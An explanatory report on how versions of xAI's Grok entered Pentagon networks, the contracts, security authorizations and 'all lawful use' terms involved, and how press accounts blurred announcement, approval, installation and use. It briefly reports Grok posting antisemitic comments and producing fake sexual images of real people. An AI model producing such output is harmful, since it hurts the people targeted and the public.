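# Military roles for Grok in Pentagon classified networks and intelligence databases

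## The networks, the databases and the government versions of Grok

Grok is a family of large language models, AI systems that answer written questions in text. xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023, builds the models and offers them to the public as a chatbot. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed a contract with xAI in July 2025 and has since brought versions of Grok into its own computer systems. It is hard to say what Grok does there because reports often don't distinguish between announcing a model, approving it, installing it and using it. Officials can announce a model long before anyone is allowed to run it, and an approved model may not be installed or, if it is installed, may not be used.

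An announcement is a public statement, by the Pentagon or by xAI, that Grok will do something or has begun to. Permission means that someone with the authority to allow it has done so. It includes both a contract, which sets out what the military may do with the model, and a security authorization, which sets out where the model may run. Installation means that the model is running on a particular network and that people there can reach it. Use means that they have given it real work, not just a trial or demonstration. Each piece of evidence below counts only towards the fact it can support, so a speech is good evidence of an announcement but poor evidence of permission, installation or use.

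The gaps between the four can be wide. In the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, a release of December 2025, officials promised Grok for early 2026 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website of AI chatbots for unclassified work. Staff could first open it there on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ("Department of War" is the name President Trump gave the Pentagon by executive order in 2025. As Vincent noted, only Congress can change the legal name.)

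Press reports also blur the line between suitability and use in smaller ways. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reported that Grok was one of four models supporting operations on the Secret and Top Secret networks. The court papers behind that report give a different count. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) summarizes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to that summary, four models can support national security applications, but only three are suitable for critical work on the classified networks. Neither figure is a count of models installed or used.

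### The network tiers

The Pentagon uses separate networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and has guarded connections to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, the level for material whose release could seriously damage national security. JWICS, which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs, holds much of the most sensitive intelligence. It carries Top Secret information, whose release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage.

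A second scale applies to cloud services, meaning computing that the Pentagon rents from a provider. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which looks after the Pentagon's shared networks, sets out this scale of Impact Levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A level reflects how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if someone leaked them, altered them or cut off access to them. The scale runs 2, 4, 5 and 6:

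- Level 2 covers data that the Pentagon has cleared for release, and some other material of low sensitivity. Users reach it over the internet.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which law or policy obliges an agency to protect.
- Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, along with the data of unclassified national security systems. Most military users reach it through NIPRNet.
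- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret, and users reach it through SIPRNet or similarly protected circuits.

DISA's scale stops at Level 6, which covers work up to Secret. DISA leaves work above Secret to other policies and notes that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services for it. Approval at Level 6 therefore does not cover JWICS, and an official who refers only to "classified networks" leaves unclear whether a model is approved for use there.

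Under DISA's rules, levels 4 and 5 may hold unclassified data that directly supports military operations. The Washington Examiner's headline *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) therefore fairly describes the August launch, since service members may well use the product for military work. But the product is approved only up to Level 5, so Secret targeting lists and intelligence reports may not be put into it.

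The Pentagon has been inconsistent about the security levels at which GenAI.mil operates. In a January 2026 release on its AI strategy, the Department of War described the site as offering models like Gemini and Grok at Level 5 "and above classification levels". On its AI website, the department certifies all GenAI.mil tools for controlled unclassified information at Level 5 and mentions nothing higher. The narrower description is more trustworthy because officials also gave only Level 5 when Grok arrived on the site.

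### Intelligence databases and who may read them

An intelligence database can hold raw material, such as intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, and reports from human sources, and the finished assessments that analysts write from it. Some databases are more like catalogs of the world's armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database, for instance, has long listed foreign bases, units and equipment, and military planners use such records when they pick targets. Which network a database is kept on depends on its contents, and much of the secrecy protects the source of a fact rather than the fact itself. An intercept that reveals a tank's position may be secret even if anyone nearby can see the tank.

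To read an entry, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know". A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with information at a given classification level. A need to know means that the person's current work requires that particular information, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on one region cannot browse the files on another out of curiosity. For the most sensitive sources, the agencies add named compartments with their own access lists.

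A language model on a network can read the databases there only if somebody connects each one to the model and the people responsible for the data agree. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a step toward such access in January 2026. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave the heads of the services and other Pentagon components 30 days to submit catalogs of their data, including data from intelligence assets. A catalog lists only what data exists and where, so the order does not prove that Grok, or any other model, had begun reading intelligence files.

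The need-to-know rule also limits how engineers can build such a system. If a model looks up documents when a user asks a question, the surrounding software can check the user's permissions and withhold anything the user isn't allowed to see. But if a report was part of the model's training data, there is no reliable way to make the model reveal its contents only to users with permission.

### What has to happen before a commercial model can run there

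A commercial chatbot normally runs in its maker's data centers and answers over the internet, but SIPRNet does not connect to the internet. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a guide for the company's cloud customers, the Pentagon requires dedicated machines in facilities approved to process classified information, inside a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. DISA requires the whole infrastructure to be separate from the provider's other systems and expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version.

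Someone has to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, onto machines inside the classified network, and do so again for every update. xAI's ordinary data centers could train the next version of a Grok that serves SIPRNet, but they could not be used to answer questions that officers type there. This isolation also affects one of xAI's main selling points. In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), xAI promised Pentagon users real-time insights from X, Musk's social network. Those posts would have to enter a closed network through some controlled transfer, and it is unclear how current they would be when they arrived.

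DISA requires two separate approvals before a service can legally be used, whatever hardware it runs on. One is the provisional authorization, for which a Pentagon component must sponsor the service and an outside assessor with government accreditation must check it against a long list of security controls. At levels 5 and 6, that list starts with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the federal government's common program for cloud security, and adds military requirements. For a Secret service that a company hosts on its own premises, DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency jointly validate the assessor's report. A DISA official then grants or refuses the authorization.

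A service with that authorization still cannot take in an office's data until the office's own authorizing official weighs the risk to its particular information and purpose and signs an authority to operate. When the Pentagon designates something as a shared service for everyone, a single enterprise-wide authority can cover all components.

DISA authorizes a specific service, not a company, so approval of the Grok on GenAI.mil does not mean that a Grok on SIPRNet is approved. An application that runs inside another company's approved cloud still needs its own authorization. The provisional assessment also does not determine whether a service is ready to connect to NIPRNet, which other policies govern. The controls protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, so a service could meet all of them and still misidentify a building.

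Access controls apply to the people who maintain a model as well as those who use it, so a company needs staff who qualify if it wants to maintain its model on a classified network. *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, a summary by the vendor Compass IT Compliance and so a weaker source than DISA, says that Level 6 access is limited to US citizens with Secret clearances. When xAI (2025) launched its government business in July of that year, it offered customers help from engineers with clearances and said that its models would "soon" be available in classified environments. It gave no date and did not name a network.

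### xAI's names and its customer in the Pentagon

The company that makes Grok appears under several names in records from 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on February 2. The subsidiary kept the name xAI LLC for some months, including in a risk policy that took effect on June 30 (xAI, 2026). In July it became SpaceXAI. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". This report uses "xAI" for simplicity.

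The Department of War used yet another name in its release of August 31, 2026, calling the new product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is also SpaceX's name for its satellite business for government customers. The label has caused some confusion. The Washington Examiner wrote that the launch came more than a year after a contract with Starshield AI, but the company that announced the July 2025 contract was xAI.

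A change of owner matters for security. DISA reviews any sale of a cloud provider that holds one of its authorizations, including a provider that only supplies the underlying cloud for another company's service. It asks for six months' notice so that military users have time to retrieve their data. Whether this rule applied to the SpaceX purchase depends on who held the authorization for whichever service carried Grok at the time. The Pentagon did not name the holder when it announced its agreement with xAI in December or when it launched Grok in August.

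The customer for all this is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI programs. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the CDAO awarded xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That figure is a ceiling, so it doesn't show how much Grok the military bought. The CDAO is also the office to which Hegseth sent the data catalogs, and it shares responsibility for spreading AI through the forces with the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Stanley heads the CDAO, so he is about as well placed as anyone to know what Grok does for the military, but his office also chose to buy it.

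The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, made its own agreement with xAI. GSA announced that agencies could get Grok models under the agreement for 42 cents each. An agency's use of Grok under this agreement is not evidence that Grok has a military role.

### Whether the government versions are the same model

xAI described two lines of product for the Pentagon in December 2025. One was a suite for everyday work at Level 5, open to all three million military and civilian staff. The other was a "family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified operations. The Level 5 product reached GenAI.mil as Grok for Government. The other name in the record, "Grok Gov Model", comes from Stanley's declaration of June 15, 2026, and he described that model as already at work inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software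 with which the military combines intelligence and manages targets. Staff could not open Grok for Government until eleven weeks later. The two names must therefore refer to separate installations, though the same model could still sit behind both.

Published descriptions of the government versions link them to the commercial Grok but don't treat them as the same product. The news site Common Dreams quoted Stanley as writing that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, and elsewhere in the declaration he used the plural, "Grok Gov Models". *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes him on "tailored functionality" for uses including military planning, logistics forecasts and medical supply. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, by the Pentagon's own reporter, Lopez, refers to "versions" of Grok and ChatGPT.

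"Derivative" could mean a model that xAI retrained on military material, or the public model with different instructions, tools and refusals. xAI offered custom models to national security customers in 2025, which makes retraining plausible but doesn't establish that xAI delivered such a model. Officials listed three reasoning modes for Grok for Government (Auto, Fast and Expert) but gave no version number. Government lawyers gave none for the Grok Gov Model either, although they repeated Stanley's claim that it has features "found in no other frontier AI model". If that is literally true, the commercial Grok lacks those features and is not exactly the same product.

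The sources establish only that the government and commercial versions of Grok share a common origin, which limits how far test results for one apply to the other. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports safety evaluations of a commercial model that accepts text and images and returns text. Most of the evaluations used a single copy of the model, although customers can also deploy several together. The results are a reasonable first guess about a government derivative of the same generation, but retraining the model, or removing a refusal that interferes with military work, could make that guess wrong.

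## Official announcements of December 2025 and January 2026

### The awards of July 2025

The CDAO (2025) announced on July 14 that xAI and three rivals would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" under contracts they won that month. Doug Matty, who ran the office at the time, named the areas as warfighting, intelligence, business and "enterprise information systems", which is roughly the department's ordinary office computing. He did not say which company would work on what, so xAI's share could have gone entirely to administrative work even though the program covered intelligence and combat.

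The CDAO added that it was already supplying generative AI in other ways. The Joint Staff and the commands that run US operations around the world had an Army workspace built on Ask Sage software. The wider department could use models inside its data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. The CDAO did not name these models. Stanley would place a version of Grok inside Maven eleven months later, but the July announcement is poor evidence that Grok was there in 2025, because it described models already in place on the day xAI got its award.

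### The agreement of December 2025

On December 22, 2025, the Pentagon and xAI each announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, which had opened earlier that month with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon described a single agreement, for the everyday product at Level 5, while xAI counted "two new partnerships", one of them for its classified models. xAI gave no date for those models and named no network or military unit that would get them. The Pentagon's release did not mention classified work, so in December the only evidence that Grok would be used on classified networks was xAI's own statement, and xAI had a commercial reason to describe its prospects generously.

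Even the Level 5 product was not ready. The Pentagon called it "newly IL5-certified", while xAI was still writing "when made generally available at IL5". Both could be right, since a product can be approved well before it is installed.

According to both statements, users would also get live information from X, which the Pentagon said would give its staff "a decisive information advantage". Most posts on X are public, so an opponent can read them too, and any advantage would have to come from finding the important ones sooner. That could be useful because people often post pictures of an explosion or a convoy before any official report exists. They also post old pictures and fakes, and neither statement explained how Grok would distinguish these from real, current ones. When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War had similarly said that the site's version of Google's Gemini grounds its answers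 in Google Search.

### Hegseth's speech at SpaceX

On January 12, 2026, Hegseth gave the speech that brought Grok's military role to wide attention. He spoke at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, where Musk introduced him. Much of the speech covered other subjects, such as military laboratories, budgets and the rules for buying weapons. The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, has three passages relevant to what Grok would do, and Hegseth made a different promise in each.

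The Pentagon also released three memoranda that day, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). Hegseth had signed the one on AI strategy on January 9. That six-page document (Department of War, 2026) sets out orders and deadlines that he only summarized on stage, so it is the better guide to his instructions. It does not mention Grok or xAI, but it refers to a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole order.

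**Grok on GenAI.mil.** Hegseth said that Grok would join the site and "go live later this month". He presented this as news, although the agreement was three weeks old. He added only the date, which narrowed the Pentagon's earlier target of "early 2026" to the end of January. He named Grok in only this one of the three promises, and it concerned a website for unclassified work.

Hegseth said that the world's leading AI models would "very soon" be "on every unclassified and classified network throughout our department". He did not name the models or give a date. Grok was presumably among them, since Musk was hosting him. But he could have kept this promise without Grok, for example by putting Gemini on SIPRNet and Claude on JWICS.

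The memorandum makes this promise hard to separate from the one about GenAI.mil. It lists GenAI.mil as one of seven "pace-setting projects", with the aim of giving leading models to all three million staff "at all classification levels". The plan was therefore to extend GenAI.mil to the classified networks, although the Pentagon had certified its tools only for Level 5. The project teams had six months, until July, to give a first demonstration. The public text did not require a model on a classified network by the end of January. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, a demanding schedule for a closed network.

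Hegseth spent longer on data than on Grok, complaining that too much of it was stuck in separate databases behind "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes" (Titles 10 and 50 are the parts of US law that govern the armed forces and much intelligence work). He told the CDAO to make "all appropriate data" available for "AI exploitation", and told Brad Hansell, the under secretary for intelligence and security, to ensure the same for intelligence data. Officials who kept blocking access could lose their jobs or their funding.

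Hegseth did not mention Grok in this passage, and "AI exploitation" covers far more than chatbots. It includes, for example, using old drone footage to train a program to recognize trucks. The Pentagon had first required the data catalogs in May 2021, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described central access to data as a four-year-old goal. That Hegseth had to repeat the order suggests that many offices had been slow to comply. His version was stronger because an office that refused a request from the CDAO now had seven days to justify itself to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

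The Department of War also changed how officials would decide whether to let a model in. Hegseth listed the authority to operate among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He ordered "any lawful use" language added to the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, so that a company's usage rules could not prohibit a lawful military task. He also asked officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it). These changes made quick approval of Grok more likely but did not themselves approve it.

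Some of the projects in the memorandum resemble the military roles that the press would soon connect with Grok. Agent Network was to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal was meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into new weapons within hours. Hegseth did not assign a company to either project. Nobody had announced that Grok would be used in the kill chain, though readers may infer it because Grok was joining the Pentagon's systems and the Pentagon wanted AI in the kill chain.

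### The reports of an end-of-January deadline

Some news outlets quickly combined Hegseth's separate promises. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), citing Fox Business, reported that the Pentagon would deploy Grok and Gemini across all its classified and unclassified networks "this month", but its next sentence quoted Hegseth as saying "very soon". SatNews (2026) also gave the end of January as the date for both kinds of network. The same list put the deployment at Level 5, which does not allow classified data, so the two entries can't both be right.

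The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth to partner with Musk’s Grok for ‘AI exploitation’ in Pentagon* (2026) gave the correct January date but treated Grok's arrival as the step that would put leading models on every network. The military affairs outlet Defense One wrote that Hegseth had announced access to Grok on classified networks, which is a reasonable guess at what he meant but goes further than what he said.

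The phrase "intelligence databases" probably comes from the Associated Press. Its article *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (Toropin and Klepper, 2026) distinguishes the two dates, but paraphrases the data order as a plan to feed data from intelligence databases into AI systems. Hegseth had spoken of data from "across our intelligence enterprise". The paraphrase is fair, since much of that data is stored in databases, but readers of a short news story about Grok could easily take "AI systems" to mean Grok.

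The most specific version of the claim, that Grok was entering classified systems and intelligence databases by the end of January, is attributed to The Times. Searches have not found the article, so it is unclear whether the newspaper is The Times of London or The New York Times, when it published the story, and whether its reporters had any source besides the speech.

The claim's value as evidence depends on its source. If an official with knowledge of the installation had told the newspaper about it, the story would be evidence that Grok was reaching classified networks in January. But a reporter could also have assembled the claim from the speech, taking the end-of-January date from GenAI.mil, the classified systems from the promise about every network, and the databases from the data order. Without the article, it is safer to treat the claim as a retelling of the speech and not as separate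 evidence.

There is also some evidence against it. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported a classified agreement with xAI on February 23 and described Claude as the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems "up to now".

### Feeding data to an AI and giving it access to a database

Even if Hegseth had promised to feed intelligence data to Grok, that would not have meant giving Grok access to the databases. Feeding data to a model usually means giving it copies of records that a person has chosen. An analyst does this by pasting a report into a chat window. Engineers could do it on a larger scale by exporting ten years of reports on ship movements and training a model on them. That model would have no connection to the database. Its training data would not include a report filed the next morning, and if an analyst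 corrected an old entry, the model would still be using the uncorrected version.

With standing access, the software around the model has its own account on the database or uses the account of the person asking. If an analyst asks which air-defense units moved last week, the software turns the question into a database search and passes the matching records to the model, which writes an answer. Repeating the search an hour later can return new records. A model working as an agent may run dozens of searches on its own, using each result to choose the next one.

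Under that arrangement, an account with wider permissions than the analyst's could retrieve records that the analyst has no need to know. If the account can also write to the database, a mistake by the model could end up in a file that other people rely on.

Hegseth's order made both arrangements easier. The catalogs that the Department of War demanded had to list system interfaces and "access mechanisms" as well as the data itself, which is the information an engineer would need to build a standing connection. For intelligence data, Hansell had the same 30 days to set up "exploitation pathways", a term that the memorandum does not define. But the CDAO's new power was to release data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within the security guidelines. These users appear to be people, because the memorandum refers to "our developers and operators" when it explains the order's purpose. The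 public text does not give Grok or any other model a database account.

### The senators' questions about service members' data

Six Democratic senators, including Jon Ossoff of Georgia, wrote to Hegseth on February 9, 2026, a day after the catalogs were due. They quoted him on making "all appropriate data" available and asked how the Pentagon would protect service members' privacy when it used Grok, and whether it already had any safeguards for handling such data with AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

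The senators linked the data order to Grok, although Hegseth had not said that the order was for Grok's benefit. Their question was still a good one, because controlled unclassified information can include personnel and medical records. A clerk could put a soldier's file into the Level 5 chatbot without anyone connecting a database to it.

The senators also asked whether X or any other outside party could see Pentagon staff's questions to Grok, its answers, or the logs of both. Even if the answers were not sensitive, an outsider who saw a week of questions about one harbor would infer that somebody was planning something there. SpaceX, already a Pentagon contractor, had bought xAI a week earlier, so the senators asked how the Pentagon would handle SpaceX's possible access to this material.

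In 2025 Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X, and shortly before the speech it had produced fake sexual images of real people. The senators also asked whether the Pentagon had looked into these incidents before the announcement and whether it had compared Grok with other models. Toropin and Klepper had asked the Pentagon about the same problems in January and got no immediate response.

The senators wanted answers by March 2. No public reply from Hegseth is known. In a separate March letter to him, posted on the U.S. Senate website, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that it was still unclear what assurances xAI had given about its handling of data. The Pentagon may have answered privately or in a classified setting, but the public record of its December and January promises about Grok includes no account of who could read the logs.

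### From a promised date to a reported fact

According to Vincent's report of the August launch, Grok missed the January date by seven months. Some accounts placed it on GenAI.mil well before August. IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* stated that Grok "followed in January" after Gemini went live on the site. The article most likely reported Hegseth's forecast as something that had already happened.

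The speech is good evidence of what Hegseth wanted. He put his name to written orders, set deadlines and threatened the jobs of people who got in the way, which is more than officials usually do for a plan they don't mean to carry out. He also anticipated the suspicion that this was another set of strategies that "brief well but don't actualize". But the speech doesn't show that Grok was deployed on any network, and the delay on GenAI.mil came at the lowest security level he had mentioned, even though an agreement had already been signed.

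Hegseth's memorandum describes some of the evidence that would show Grok was being used. In it, the Department of War told the CDAO to measure how much people used each AI system and how it affected their missions, and to decide which systems kept their funding largely on the basis of those figures. Neither Hegseth nor xAI gave any such figures for Grok in their announcements. GenAI.mil had no figures for Grok because its users could not open it yet.

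## Press reports of the February 2026 agreement

xAI had claimed a partnership for classified work in December, but the first report that the Pentagon had signed one came on February 23, 2026, in The New York Times. Axios credited the Times and added the word of one Defense official, whom it did not name, that the agreement let the military use Grok in classified systems. xAI did not respond to Axios's questions. The Times relied on unnamed sources as well, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*, which summarized the article more cautiously: the deal "could allow" Grok access to those systems. No public copy of the agreement is known.

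Other outlets soon described the agreement in firmer terms. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) said that the Pentagon had "announced" an agreement to deploy xAI's model across classified networks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that xAI "was approved for use in classified settings", and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* described a deal for Grok "to start operating on the classified cloud". No known report from that week identifies a security authorization for Grok on any classified network, so "approved" may have meant only that the Pentagon had signed a contract.

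Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell did comment on the record that week. In The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), he said that the department was excited to have xAI "onboard" and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". The article was about Grok in classified settings, but GenAI.mil is an unclassified website.

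### How a description of the systems became a list of tasks

Axios wrote that, until the agreement, Anthropic's Claude was the only model the military had on the systems where its "most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations take place". Many accounts of the agreement turn this description of what people do on those systems into a list of jobs for Grok. Axios did not report that its official had listed tasks for Grok, or that xAI had agreed to Grok's use in any of this work.

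An earlier version of the list appeared on February 15, when Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) named "weapons development, intelligence collection, and battlefield operations" as the most sensitive areas in which the Pentagon wanted to use AI without limits set by the companies. The Pentagon was pressing four companies for this freedom, so the list applied to ChatGPT and Gemini as much as to Grok.

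After February 23, the wording changed slightly with each report. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* described the systems as "tasks" and said that only Claude had been allowed to do them. *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026) said the deal allowed the military to use Grok in "high-stakes environments, including weapons development and intelligence analysis". Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a machine-written summary, listed all three as uses the Pentagon had approved for Grok and attributed this to The Times. The Times article has not been found, so either the newspaper or the summarizer could have made this last change.

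The first item also changed, from intelligence "collection" on February 15 to intelligence "work" on February 23 and then intelligence "analysis" by early March. Collection means gathering material, for example by intercepting a call or photographing a base, and analysis means interpreting what was gathered. A language model is much better suited to analysis, which may be why the later wording seemed natural, but no official is known to have announced the change.

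The later versions are still partly right about what the contract permits. If it covers any lawful task at any classification level, then an analyst may ask Grok to summarize Secret reports, an engineer may have it check a missile's software, and an operations officer may have it draft an order. Classified networks do carry such work, and The Decoder, relaying Reuters, gave mission planning and weapons targeting as examples. They also carry a great deal of routine office work, so Grok could be used on SIPRNet mainly to shorten briefing notes, even though other people plan strikes on the same network.

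Grok would also need a way onto those networks. Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Both companies were already on the classified networks. The February reports did not name a cloud or an application that would give users access to Grok.

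The closest thing to evidence about weapons development concerned a separate program. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was the only leading AI lab to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. It also reported that OpenAI's role was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions and did not include controlling drones or selecting targets. The bid shows that xAI was willing to do weapons work, but not that the Pentagon gave it the work or that it would have used Grok.

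### What "all lawful use" permits

xAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's main condition also reached the public through unnamed people. A senior administration official told Axios, for its February 19 article, that one lab had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. Another source identified the lab as xAI.

AI companies normally give customers a list of forbidden uses, which can be stricter than the law. A company that accepts "all lawful use" gives up its own list for the military, leaving only the limits that already bind the military. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to bystanders. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict what the government may do with Americans' private information. Pentagon directives also bind its staff, but a defense secretary can rewrite them without going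 to Congress.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the most important directive here. Last reissued in January 2023, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, including certain defenses against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

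"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning in Directive 3000.09, so the amount of human control can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive also has little bearing on the job a language model is most likely to get. Suppose Grok reads a hundred reports and ranks ten buildings as possible targets, and an officer picks one and orders the strike. Grok influenced the choice, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. The directive's senior review therefore does not apply, even if the officer has only thirty seconds to look at the list, though the law of war still does.

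It is also unclear who would notice a breach of the agreement. One person told Axios that after-the-fact oversight of how the military had used a model was part of "the whole game". Axios's sources disagreed about whether even Anthropic, which had worked on classified networks since 2024, could see enough to know that the military was following Anthropic's terms. xAI would face the same difficulty on a network that its staff cannot access without clearances.

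The "all lawful use" standard governs what the Pentagon may ask for, but a model can still refuse a lawful request because of its training. Axios reported that xAI, Google and OpenAI had agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Axios also wrote that the standard hardly mattered for unclassified work, where one source said people would be making PowerPoint slides, not autonomous weapons.

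### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to accept the standard and would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials told Axios that these categories contained too much gray area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a company or risk Claude blocking one unexpectedly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave another reason, reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). After the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Michael feared that a refusal during the next operation would put troops at risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic told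 Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract would have permitted missile defense. The Pentagon's late offer used some of the company's wording, but Anthropic thought it left the department too free to set the restrictions aside, Bloomberg Government reported. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to do so, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep military contractors from using its products in their military work. Anthropic said it would challenge the label in court.

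### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day and published parts of it on February 28. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) is the closest thing to a public text of what the Pentagon was offering that week. The agreement also lets the military use the model "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but adds conditions.

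The contract bars the military from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09 as requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before the military deploys it. On paper, these terms add little to the rules that already bound the Pentagon.

OpenAI put more weight on how it would supply the model. The model would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI would keep its own safety software around it, including classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using a model. Engineers with security clearances would help the military use it. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a cloud-only model could not power one. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link,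 but it doesn't cover a model in a data center that suggests targets to an officer, a use OpenAI did not claim to have ruled out.

OpenAI also maintained that the contract fixes the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood in February, so that a later and looser policy would not apply to its models. The published wording supports this best for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date at all. (The years attached to the surveillance laws are just part of their names.)

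On March 2 OpenAI announced further wording that bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. A deal for classified systems can therefore exclude the agencies that hold much of the most sensitive intelligence.

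xAI is not known to have published anything comparable. It is unclear whether xAI kept any safety software of its own around Grok, whether the military may run Grok on a device in the field, or whether the intelligence agencies may use it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and Michael said in early March that he wanted to give them all "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one supplier. xAI may have ended up with similar protections, then, but it had signed before OpenAI did and had less reason to ask for them, having already accepted the standard without any publicly known conditions.

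### Officials' doubts about Grok

Officials who wanted to replace Claude acknowledged that it would be difficult. One of them told Axios in mid-February that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. After xAI signed, Axios reported that it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude or how long that would take. The Times wrote, in a sentence that Abdullahi quoted, that the xAI model "is not considered as advanced or as reliable as Anthropic’s". The sentence does not attribute this view to anyone. Engadget attributed it to "officials", which is plausible, since the Times had been talking to them.

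Gregory Allen spoke to the Journal under his own name. He used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy and now advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance right now" across everything that mattered to the military.

None of these people is known to have published test results to support the comparison, and part of the gap had little to do with the models. Michael described Anthropic as "deeply embedded" in the department and said that its competitors had been slower to place their engineers with customers. More xAI engineers with clearances might have fixed that, but a better Grok would not have. The judgments also concern the Grok of February 2026 and are weak evidence about later versions. Officials were right, at least, that the change would be difficult. The Pentagon was still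 moving classified work off Claude in September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Playing the enemy in war games

The February reports credited Grok with only one specific military ability. According to the Journal, people familiar with the discussions said US officials had found Grok effective at "imitating an adversarial actor", which is useful in war gaming. In a war game, people simulate a conflict on paper or on a computer, and some of them make the enemy's decisions.

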